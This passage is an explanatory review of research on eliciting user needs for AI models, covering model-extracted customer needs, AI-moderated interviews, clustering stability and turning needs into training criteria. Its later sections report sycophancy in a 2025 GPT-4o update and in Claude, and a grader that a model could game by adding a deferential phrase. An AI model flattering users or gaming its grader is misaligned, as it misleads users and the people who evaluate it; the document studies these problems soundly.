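In 2019 the last step, turning a customer's sentence into a need, still required a person. In their 2026 paper, Timoshenko and colleagues asked whether a language model could do this. A market research firm gave them 1,549 examples, each pairing a customer's words with the need that a professional had drawn from them. The examples covered ten kinds of product, such as hearing aids and snow-removal equipment. The researchers used most of these pairs, plus a few sentences containing no need, to fine-tune (further train) Vicuna 13B, a small open model, on this one task.

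The main test used wood stain, which was not among the ten. For each of 150 review sentences, three professionals saw a need written by an analyst, one from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model, without knowing which was which. The fairest comparison is for the 90 sentences from which analysts had actually drawn a need:

| Evaluators' judgment | Analysts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
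|---|---|---|---|
| It is a customer need | 81% | 33% | 92% |
| It has enough detail | 94% | 73% | 89% |
| It follows from the review | 91% | 90% | 98% |

The original model's output usually reflected the review's meaning but wasn't a usable need. From one review, an analyst wrote "Able to see what surface areas I have already covered", while the model produced "Easy to see coverage". Across all 150 sentences, the fine-tuned model's outputs counted as needs slightly more often than the analysts' did, and did about as well on detail.

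Another 30 sentences were ones the firm had dismissed as uninformative. The evaluators thought that 87% of the needs the fine-tuned model drew from them followed from the text. The analysts may have missed something in those sentences, but the model also tends strongly to turn whatever it reads into a need. When the researchers gave it an arithmetic problem about a team that prioritized a third of its 24 customer needs, it replied, "Able to prioritize the most important customer needs". A developer who used such a model would need someone to remove needs that no user would recognize.

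A second part of the wood-stain study compared how many needs each method found. The fine-tuned model read all 14,341 sentences, while the analysts read the selected 1,000. Other analysts merged the two sets of needs into a list of 117, in 30 groups. The model found 85% of the 117 needs and at least one in every group. The original analysts found 49% of the needs and covered 24 of the groups. They missed, for example, the wish for products that make wood easier to maintain.

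The model read 14 times as much as the person did, so this isn't evidence that it reads better. But it shows what a developer gains when reading takes little time. At the speed the researchers report, the model could process all the sentences in about two hours on a single graphics chip. People still did the merging. Tracing a sample of 2,000 of the model's statements to the final list took several months, though companies rarely need that step.

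In another study, the model and the analysts worked from the same 20 interviews with current and potential members of a professional association for product developers. The analysts found 97 needs after removing duplicates, and the model found 124. The merged list had 143 needs. The model had found 80% of them, so the analysts had found at least 28 that it missed. The market research firm judged that the missed needs were close to others already on the list and had little effect on its recommendations, but the firm uses the model in its own work, so it has an interest in that conclusion. One useful finding was that newcomers felt like outsiders because veteran members talked in acronyms.

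In a test on oral care, the fine-tuned model beat the analysts by a much wider margin. But those analysts had matched sentences to existing needs instead of writing new ones, so the comparison favors the model.

Smaller companies could probably afford this approach. Timoshenko and colleagues used software trained to imitate the evaluators, and estimated that 600 examples were enough for fine-tuning and that a model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one with 14 billion. Detailed instructions and ten examples in the prompt improved the original Vicuna model, but not enough to replace fine-tuning. Vicuna dates from 2023, though, so a current model might do well with instructions alone.

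Any model that reads the text can find only needs that people have expressed in some form, and none can yet identify which needs matter most.

### What the same budget buys

Models can reduce the cost of conducting interviews as well as reading them. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of interviewing American homeowners about windows and doors, with a planned budget of about $5,000 for each at market prices. One used an AI interviewer that asked spoken questions and followed up on the answers, another had people record answers to fixed questions, and the third used professional interviewers.

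A half-hour AI interview cost about $33: $10 for the participant, $20 for the interviewing platform and $3.33 for the recruitment service. A professional interviewer cost about $150 for the same length of time, not including the participant's payment. The budget should have covered 30 professional interviews, but no-shows left the researchers with 24. They had 139 usable AI interviews and 154 usable interviews with fixed questions.

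For the same money, the AI interviews uncovered the most needs. The coverage formula helps explain why they found more than the professional ones. If 2% of people would voice a need, 24 professional interviews have a 62% chance of missing it, while 139 AI interviews have a 6% chance. Even if the AI interviewer were half as good at drawing out the need, the chance of missing it would be only 25%. The AI interviews were about as deep as the professional ones, although people sounded more positive and engaged with a human interviewer.

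The AI interviewer also did better than fixed questions, probably because it asked follow-up questions. The number of interviews can't explain the difference, since slightly more people answered the fixed questions. This comparison is more reliable than the one with professional interviews, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the AI interviewer or the fixed questions but recruited the participants for professional interviews separately.

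Follow-up questions were less useful for prediction. Deng and colleagues used each person's answers to build a "digital twin", a language model that imitates the person, and used it to predict that person's reactions to advertisements. Twins built from the AI interviews were no more accurate than those built from fixed questions, so a company that wanted only to predict reactions could use fixed questions.

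At these prices, clustering logs can find some rare needs for less money than interviews can. Suppose that users have 100 conversations a year on average, and that one user in 1,000 asks once a year how to talk to a parent with dementia. The question would appear in one conversation in 100,000, and clustering could find it for about $3,000 in computing. Even if everyone with this need mentioned it when asked, a researcher would have to spend $100,000 on about 3,000 AI interviews to have a 95% chance of hearing about it.

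Interviews have the advantage for needs that people don't type into a chat. Clustering more conversations won't reveal that colleagues feel slighted by emails an AI has written. If one person in ten would mention this in an interview, about 30 AI interviews, costing $1,000 in total, would probably be enough to find it.

### The missing comparison for AI models

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the toothbrush study for AI models, which would merge the needs from logs, interviews and experts into one list and count how many each method found. In software design, *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements* (2025) comes fairly close. It compared a survey, interviews and focus groups as ways to find out what people need software to explain. The survey produced 364 distinct needs, the interviews 133 and the focus groups 27. But the interviews produced far more per person, at 10.7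 needs compared with 3.2 in the focus groups and 1.7 in the survey.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers used a ready-made taxonomy of explanation needs. Interviews produced the most distinct needs per person (14.8) when researchers introduced the taxonomy later, and the most per hour of staff time (12.4) when they used it directly. An expert's list can therefore make interviews more efficient, but people may mention fewer needs of their own if they see it too early.

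This study didn't include usage logs. To add them for an AI model, researchers would need people who agreed both to share their conversations and to be interviewed, and experts who wrote their list without seeing the conversations or interviews. The hardest part would be merging the lists. "Rewrite an email" from a log and "more time with my family" from an interview might describe the same person on the same evening, and each method's score would depend on whether researchers counted them as one need or two.

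Until someone does this, a developer can compare the methods more easily on cost than on coverage. The table lists interviews conducted by people and by AI separately because their prices differ so much.

| Method | Money | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert taxonomy | Mainly the experts' pay | About a year for seven scholars to write the Islamic-ethics data | Qualified experts; no user data |
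| Clustering | About $49 in computing per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, plus staff and engineering | Staff hours to word questions and check groups | A large usage log, which usually only the developer has |
| Interviews by people | About $150 per half hour for the interviewer (Deng and colleagues); participants also need paying, such as $150 each for STELA's 90-minute sessions | More than 250 staff hours for 30 interviews, including analysis (Griffin and Hauser) | Willing participants; outside researchers can do it |
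| Interviews by AI | About $33 per half hour, before analysis (Deng and colleagues) | One week for Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, before analysis | Willing participants and an interviewing system |

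## Does the same method give the same list twice?

A developer who uses a list of needs will want to know whether repeating the method would produce the same list. Suppose an analysis of usage logs counts 4,000 conversations about skin moles in January and 3,000 in June. Fewer people may be asking about moles, but the algorithm may also have moved some of the conversations into a neighboring group, or a different analyst may have excluded questions about the cost of a dermatologist. To tell whether users have changed, the developer has to know how much the count varies because of the algorithm and the analysts alone.

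### Measuring agreement between two sets of clusters

Two runs of a clustering system rarely produce matching titles, so researchers usually check which items ended up together. A standard measure, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), considers every possible pair of items:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{B-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S_1+S_2)-E},\qquad E=\frac{S_1S_2}{N}$$

N is the total number of pairs. S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second runs put in the same group, and B is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same group. E is the value of B expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

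Suppose two runs sort six conversations as follows:

| Conversation | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mole dangerous? | Health | Health |
| What is causing this rash? | Health | Health |
| Is a dermatologist worth the money? | Health | Money |
| Why did my insurer reject my claim? | Money | Money |
| How do I get my deposit back? | Money | Money |
| Can I afford this rent? | Money | Money |

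The first run groups together six of the 15 pairs, the second groups together seven, and four pairs are together in both. An overlap of 6 × 7/15, or 2.8 pairs, would be expected by chance. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, even though only one conversation has moved and it would fit in either group. In a large log, thousands of conversations would have to move to lower the index this far.

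Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, measured this for a system built much like Clio. The system used k-means to sort 2,258 short descriptions of how software teams work into 56 clusters. K-means starts from randomly placed centers, and when the researchers reran it three times from other starting points, the new clusters scored only 0.27 to 0.31 for agreement with the original ones. Roughly, two descriptions that shared a cluster in one run had a 30% chance of sharing one in the next.

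Other systems do better. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an index of about 0.72 for standard topic-clustering software when only the random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices) changes. The result depends on the texts, the algorithm and the number of groups, so a developer would have to measure it on their own log.

### What moves the groups

Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite also grouped their 56 clusters into eight broad families. They then changed one setting at a time and counted how many descriptions stayed in the same family.

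| Change | Stayed in the same family |
|---|---|
| New random start | 71–72% |
| 45 clusters | 70.5% |
| 75 clusters | 72.7% |
| Another embedding model | 65.7% |
| Another clustering algorithm (average linkage) | 55.2% |
| Random assignment, for comparison | About 43% |

Changing the number of clusters altered the clusters about as much as rerunning the algorithm with the same settings. The broad families were more stable than the clusters inside them, but the test was lenient because the researchers matched each new cluster to the existing families instead of forming new ones. The lower stability of the narrow clusters is a problem for developers, because those clusters are the most useful for writing criteria.

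However, forming fewer groups from the start doesn't necessarily help. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) tested an older kind of topic model with nine different numbers of topics. The random seed mattered most with five topics and least with 200.

Small changes in settings can also alter the number of groups. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) grouped screenshots of 73 website homepages under 60 combinations of settings and got between three and 12 groups. The groups could change between software versions even when the random seed stayed the same. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025), one set of utterances produced between two and 114 topics, depending on the settings.

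Researchers often use their own judgment to choose the number of topics. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) first sorted each country's conversations into 500 small clusters. The researchers then merged these, looking for natural breaks and aiming for about 50 topics per country. They ended up with 50 for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan. The differences may come from where the researchers saw a break, so Brazil's lower count doesn't show that Brazilians use ChatGPT for fewer things.

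The language model that writes the summaries is another source of variation. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite had one model restate every description in a plain sentence and a second model restate a tenth of them. The two versions of a description had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means their embeddings point in the same direction), compared with 0.55 for unrelated descriptions. The models therefore mostly agreed on the meaning, but a description near the border between two groups could still be placed in either one, depending on which model summarized it.

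The broad categories also depend on which model builds them. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite had two Claude models sort the 56 clusters into families, five times each. One model put everything about peer review into a single family, while the other split it into several. Even two sorts by the same model had an average index of only 0.54 to 0.58, partly because each sort used a different random 80% of the clusters.

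Whether the embedding model or the language model affects the groups more depends on the system's design. *RAILS* (2026) found that changing the language model affected the groups far more than changing the embedding model did. But in that system the embeddings only suggest possible labels, and the language model decides. Clio's embeddings determine the groups before any model names them, so the choice of embedding model probably matters more there.

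Two runs can have a low index without either being wrong. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, describe clustering as a problem with no single right answer. For example, academic abstracts could be grouped by topic, method or dataset. Conversations also form a continuum, so even runs that group them on the same basis can reasonably draw the borders in different places. This becomes a problem when someone treats the size of one group as a fact about users. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several Clio clusters may describe the same behavior. If one run puts a need in a single cluster and the next splits it evenly between two, the need would appear to have lost half its users.

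### Do the same themes come back?

A product team may not care which conversations are in a group as long as the same themes appear each time. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, tested this with eight language models. They gave each model the same 100 pieces of customer feedback up to ten times and asked for the main reasons people wrote, their main problems and their most important feature requests. For every two runs, they calculated "theme churn":

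$$\text{churn}=1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}$$

Churn is the share of themes across two answers that have no match in meaning in the other answer. If two lists of five themes have two in common, six of the ten themes are unmatched, so churn is 0.6. The most stable model averaged 0.62 and the least stable 0.88, so even the most stable one replaced more than half of its themes from one run to the next, on average.

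Some of this churn comes from differences in wording. Bagal and colleagues compared the embeddings of theme titles and chose a similarity threshold above which two titles counted as a match. In a second test of the most stable model, churn was 0.55 at that threshold, 0.36 at a looser one and 0.81 at a stricter one. The exact figures are therefore not very informative, but about a third of the themes changed even at the loosest threshold.

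*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) found much better agreement. A model built a taxonomy of the ways AI models reason five times, each with a different random seed. Most themes appeared in at least four of the five taxonomies. Early on, many features had turned up in only one or two runs, but the other runs found them as the model read more examples. The customer-feedback models had to pick a few top themes, which probably explains part of the difference. If ten complaints are about equally common, chance largely decides which three a model picks.

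Even if a method gives the same list every time, the list could be wrong. A system that filed every conversation under "General assistance", for example, would be perfectly consistent. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) shows that a topic model can repeatedly return similar topics without recovering the true pattern in the data.

### When two people read the same passage

Researchers who code interviews also have to allow for chance agreement. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each one expresses the need for an answer that fits the circumstances the user described:

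| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 passages, which sounds good. But both say no most of the time, so they would often agree even if they labeled passages at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

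The correction matters most for rare needs. If the coders both said yes to one passage out of 100, disagreed on five and both said no to the other 94, they would agree 95% of the time, but kappa would be only about 0.26. The physicians who judged HealthBench answers agreed in 77.5% of cases, which works out to a kappa of about 0.36. People also disagree with their own earlier labels, as the repeated labeling in the oral-care study showed.

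Many interpretive researchers think agreement is the wrong test. In their view, a code records what one reader understood, and a reader with a different background may notice something equally real. Requiring coders to agree on whether a complaint is about a forgotten fact or an unwanted warning could remove one of two useful ideas. Researchers can also easily raise kappa by choosing obvious codes, such as "mentions a doctor", that reveal little about what anyone needs.

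This objection is strong while researchers are still looking for needs, and Shelby and colleagues took a similar view when they settled differences through discussion. It is much weaker once a company starts counting. If one team applies a code to 25% of conversations and another applies it to 20%, the company can't tell whether the five-percentage-point difference came from its users or from how its staff coded the conversations.

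Replacing the second human evaluator with a model doesn't remove the problem. In *TaxoAdapt* (2025), language models and one human evaluator agreed on 70% to 90% of judgments about the quality of a taxonomy. *TaxoAdapt* describes this as strong agreement but doesn't correct for chance. If the model and the person had each approved 90% of the items, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44.

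Two models can disagree just as widely. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite asked two Claude models the same three yes-or-no questions about 15,378 actions. Kappa was about 0.45 for two of the questions and 0.20 for the third, which asked whether an action could apply when an AI system did part of the work. The researchers kept an action only if both models answered yes to all three questions, which guards against one model's mistaken yes but not against a mistake that both models tend to make.

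A single model is usually more consistent with itself. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) had three models each score the same taxonomies five times on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores averaged between 0.26 and 0.50 points.

### Experts change their criteria as they grade

A dermatologist might start by requiring an answer to name the warning signs of skin cancer. After reading one that names them all in Latin, she might add that a patient must be able to understand the answer, and some answers she had already passed would then fail.

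In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched developers use a tool for grading model outputs. The developers needed criteria in order to grade, but they also refined those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and compared it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes students make. The criteria depended on the answers people saw, so a new model with new kinds of mistakes could change them again. They could not say whether criteria eventually settle, though participants might have reached a stable list with another hour or two of grading.

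*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both domain experts and ordinary users revised their criteria after seeing a model's outputs. The researchers worry more about the experts, whose criteria are supposed to come from professional knowledge rather than from those outputs. They also ask whether the participants had learned something general or were reacting to a few examples. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of dermatologists different sets of answers. If both groups ended up with similar criteria, the revisions would probably be improvements. If not, each list would mostly reflect the examples that group had seen.

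Keeping the wording of the criteria fixed doesn't stop judgments from drifting either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators applied the same criteria to chatbot answers in successive rounds. At first they mostly took the answers literally. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to trust an answer because it had many, without consistently checking their quality. They had become more familiar with the criteria but were not necessarily judging more accurately.

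Some designers now treat drift as normal. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that helps people derive criteria from outputs instead of asking them for a complete list beforehand. This seems right for writing a first list. But a developer who wants to compare this year's model with last year's has to either stop revising the criteria or regrade the old answers under the new ones.

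### When users really do change

Successive reports on Claude and ChatGPT show changes too large for method alone to explain. The ten most common tasks made up 21% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025 and 23% that August, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic's new economic primitives reveal who uses Claude for what*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that this share reached 24% in November and fell to 19% in February 2026. Coding and related tasks peaked at 40% in March 2025 and had fallen to 35% by February 2026.

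Some of that movement has other explanations. Coding was shifting from the chat site to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so people may have been writing more code with Claude while the chat log showed less. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) also notes that the February figures use the 2019 edition of the government's occupation codes, whereas earlier reports used the 2010 edition. If the new edition split a common task in two, the top ten tasks' share of use would shrink even if nobody's requests had changed.

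The results also depend on which week is sampled. Until mid-2026, each Economic Index report drew on seven days of conversations. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report switched to continuous sampling and found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% on weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who sampled only that week could greatly overestimate how often people need help with taxes.

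A use of ChatGPT can fall as a share of messages while its total grows. Work's share fell between June 2024 and July 2025, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* notes that work messages more than tripled in that time, while non-work messages grew about eightfold. kuber.studio's *How People use ChatGPT and Why You Should Care* reports that writing fell from 36% of use to 24%. If all messages grew about 5.5-fold over the same period, writing requests still grew more than 3.5-fold, and a developer would be wrong to conclude from the falling share that users needed less help with writing.

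New features create new uses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026). Uses can also move to other products. OpenAI thinks technical work is probably moving from the chat product to its coding agent, Codex, which these figures exclude.

### Fixed labels and fresh clusters

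OpenAI can report such trends because it uses the prompts it wrote for the 2025 study to classify a sample of 100,000 messages from each month. Fixed labels can reveal small changes. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) compared two Anthropic reports and found that translation jobs rose from 0.63% to 0.71% of Claude use. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference in samples of a million conversations, though an unusual week could.

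But a fixed label can hide new uses. A person who uploads a photograph of a mole and a person who asks whether a picture is a deepfake might both fall under "analyze an image". If the second use grew from nothing to a tenth of the category, the monthly chart would show only a small rise in image analysis.

Fresh clusters could reveal questions about deepfakes in the first month that enough people asked them. But they can't easily show a trend, because the groups cover different questions each time. If one run produces "Check whether images are authentic" and the next produces "Evaluate online information and media", their counts can't be compared directly.

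Sometimes a whole classification scheme becomes outdated because people start using the model differently. By June 2026, many people were giving Claude long tasks to carry out by itself, and Anthropic decided that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used it. The company added a classifier that sorts conversations into more than 30 types by what they produce, such as an explanation, a report or an app. The new categories describe current use better, but they have no earlier figures for comparison unless Anthropic labels old conversations.

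### Keeping a list stable without freezing it

The cheapest precaution is to run the clustering several times and keep the groups that recur. Most of the computing cost of a Clio run is for reading the conversations, so regrouping the same 100,000 summaries would add less than $4 each time. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite did something similar to group clusters into families. They used all five of the model's sorts and merged clusters only if, on average, at least half of the relevant sorts had put them together.

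Löwe and Silcock build the repetition into their system. Six or seven AI agents each read a sample of the texts and draft a taxonomy. Another agent merges the drafts and marks as less certain any category that appeared in only one of them. A final agent tries to fit texts that none of the others have seen into the merged categories. The uncertain categories deserve a second look from developers, since a rare need could easily appear in just one sample.

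Once a list is good enough, the developer can store it and have a model apply it instead of inventing new themes each time. Bagal and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pieces of feedback and one Claude model. Theme churn was 0.10 with a stored taxonomy, compared with 0.77 when the model worked from the raw feedback. With the stored taxonomy, any theme that appeared in two runs had the same count in both. Results were far less consistent when the model was only told to use consistent labels and boundaries. But the stored system began with feedback that was already labeled, so they did not test whether building the taxonomy again would give the same result. They also did not measure whether its themes were correct.

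A stored list needs a category for requests that don't fit, and someone has to monitor that category. OpenAI's classifier uses the label "other" for clear requests that aren't on the list and "unclear" for messages it can't interpret. In the published data, OpenAI combines both with questions about ChatGPT itself. An outsider who saw this combined category grow couldn't tell whether people had found a new use or were writing less clearly. OpenAI's staff could cluster the "other" messages every month and add a category when the same kind of request kept appearing.

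Adding a category changes the list, so the developer should give each version a number and a date. OpenAI does this with its usage data, which had reached version 3.0 by October 2026, and asks researchers to cite the version they used (*Download data and methodology*, 2026). The labeling model and its instructions need version numbers too. For *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers told a grading model to choose the lower score whenever two seemed to fit. Adding an instruction like that can lower the scores even if the answers are no worse.

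A developer can measure the effect of any such change by labeling the same conversations with both the old and new versions. If the old version puts 4% of them under health and the new one puts 5%, a jump of one percentage point in the month of the switch is not evidence that users changed their behavior. This requires keeping some old conversations, or at least their summaries, and a company that promises to delete users' data may not be able to do that.

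## How does a list of needs become a criterion for training or testing a model?

A developer can't learn how a model should behave from a list of needs alone, even if the list is stable and its counts are reliable. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted roughly 38,000 conversations about personal guidance by subject and found that 12% were about relationships.

The 12% doesn't show whether Claude should help at all, let alone whether it should tell people to leave their partners, help them think it over or suggest a counselor. If 12% of people had asked how to read a partner's private messages, most developers would still want the model to refuse.

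Counts help a developer set priorities once it has a standard for judging responses. Anthropic had to decide for itself that sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or praise of the user, was a fault. It judged Claude sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations and 38% of those about spirituality. But the usage log showed that relationships came up more often, in 12% of guidance conversations. Sycophantic relationship conversations therefore made up 0.12 × 0.25, or 3%, of all guidance conversations, and a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic worked on relationships first.

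### From a cluster title to a rule

Suppose clustering produces a group called "Judge whether a partner is being manipulative" (an invented title). A developer can turn it into a criterion in five steps, starting with a statement of the need. The title describes what users ask for but not why. Some may be deciding whether to leave, while others may want to prepare for a difficult conversation or hear that they aren't imagining things. Until follow-up interviews show what these users want, the developer might state the need as "understand the situation well enough to decide what to do". If interviews showed that most wanted comfort, the stated need and the resulting criterion would be different.

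Next, the developer collects cases, especially ones that models handle badly. Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial cases in which the user criticizes Claude's first assessment or adds a flood of one-sided detail. The developer also needs cases in which the user's partner really is dangerous, because a rule against taking sides would otherwise seem to have no drawbacks.

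The developer then decides what a good answer does, which authorities disagree about. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with the top-voted human advice on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. The models often matched the human commenters in how frequently they used words such as "gaslighting", but were much less likely to recommend leaving the relationship. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favored leaving, many of them about abuse or threats, the models recommended it about half as often as people did.

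Van Nuenen doesn't treat the forum's advice as the correct answer, because its votes favor bluntness and its members tend to assume that the person can afford to leave. Anthropic's standard, by contrast, is that Claude should not agree that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" someone after hearing only that person's account. The forum's members might call that evasive. A developer could reasonably combine the two approaches by having the model say plainly that a behavior is serious without claiming to know the partner's motives.

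"Be honest but balanced" would be too vague for a grader, so the fourth step is to write rules that someone can check against a conversation:

- The answer identifies which of the behaviors described are a cause for concern and explains why.
- It doesn't present the partner's motives, or a diagnosis of the partner, as fact.
- If the user describes violence or threats, it explains how to get help before discussing anything else.
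- If the user objects without adding new facts, the model doesn't change its assessment.

Finally, the developer has several graders apply the rules to the same answers. If they disagree about whether "he said I'd regret leaving" is a threat, the rule needs an example. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic ran two pilots on public data and revised its definitions until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. Even specialists may still disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If the graders' criteria shift as they work, the early answers need regrading.

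Graders can agree and still reward the wrong thing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of conversations that may weaken users' judgment, used a model to grade whether answers respected users' autonomy. The grader sometimes gave different grades to two answers with identical advice because only one included a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained with that grader could learn to add the phrase without otherwise changing its behavior.

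Once the rules work, the developer can train on them. For each artificial case, Anthropic had Claude write two answers and had another copy of Claude grade them against the constitution. To test the new models, Anthropic gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which made it harder for the new models to change course. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 and also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says much else changed between the two models, so it can't tell how much the new training data contributed.

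OpenAI followed similar steps for rare mental health emergencies. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company wrote guides to good and bad answers, had outside experts review them and trained GPT-5 to follow them. Clinicians then found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. In OpenAI's automated test, the share of good answers rose from 27% for an earlier GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. The two improvements aren't directly comparable because they were measured against different models.

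### When users reward the wrong answer

Developers who train a model on users' ratings still need to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, which it released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

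OpenAI also relied on users when deciding whether to release the update. The small group who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it, so the rule had little influence compared with the favorable numbers from users.

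Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem with ratings of Claude. They first examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks. A user might come to believe something false, let Claude decide what is right or important, or hand over a personal decision, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude wrote. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These are mostly estimates of potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next.

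The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But ratings were lower than average in conversations where users appeared to have sent messages Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations highly.

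This exception matters for how a developer fixes the problem. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people a week later might well reveal that they regret a message, but it would be much less likely to reveal a problem if someone is still convinced that their colleagues are spying on them.

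The ratings don't prove that users like having their judgment weakened. Users who rate conversations may be unusual, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so some may have liked Claude's warmth and barely noticed its advice. Users also had no alternative answer for comparison. Still, if these risks had bothered users at the time, the ratings should have been lower.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers use such models in training, and Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. This changed the share of risky answers little. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that developers who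 want to discourage this behavior need a more specific criterion than "helpful, honest and harmless".

### The objection from paternalism

The users in these conversations typed "what should I do?" and "write this for me", and usually accepted the answer. A company that trains its model to hold back is putting its own judgment ahead of theirs. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, and that deferring can be reasonable. They also warn that a model that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower the user, even if the intent is good.

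*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI that helps people flourish, but it too warns of paternalism. It distinguishes guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that someone else imposes. For example, a man might ask a model to talk him out of texting his former wife when he is angry. If the model later resists his request for help with such a text, it is following his own instructions. A company that made the model resist everyone's angry texts would be imposing a goal on people who never agreed to it.

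The objection is strongest when an adult makes a clear request about their own life. Someone who asks for a message ending a relationship should probably get one, perhaps after a question about what they want to say. The objection is much weaker for false beliefs. A person who describes being followed and asks "am I crazy?" presumably wants to know the truth, so replying "CONFIRMED" doesn't respect that wish. For the same reason, the rule against presenting a partner's motives as fact is easier to defend than a rule against ever recommending that someone leave. The first rule limits what the model claims to know and leaves the decision to the user.

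Letting users choose how a model behaves would answer part of the objection. OpenAI conceded that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities. But a person who is losing touch with reality might choose the most agreeable one, so a developer still has to decide which protections users can switch off. Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before autonomy when someone is in an acute crisis.

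### Aims from the public, rules from experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) let the public decide what a model should achieve and experts decide how. They argue that when people rank a chatbot's answers, as participants did in OpenAI's public survey, their rankings combine what they want with their predictions about which answer will achieve it. Suppose Alice wants a chatbot to maximize the chance that someone in a health crisis survives. Without medical training, she may misjudge which answer does that and rank the wrong one first. Her ranking may then hide the fact that she and a doctor want the same thing.

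The researchers tried their method on three kinds of mental health question: informational, non-urgent and high-risk.

1. About 300 Americans discussed example conversations and proposed outcomes that a chatbot should bring about or avoid, and values it should respect. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts.
3. About 300 Americans voted on the results. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group.
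4. Experts, with help from GPT-4, wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question. They then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.
5. GPT-4o graded answers according to the rules.

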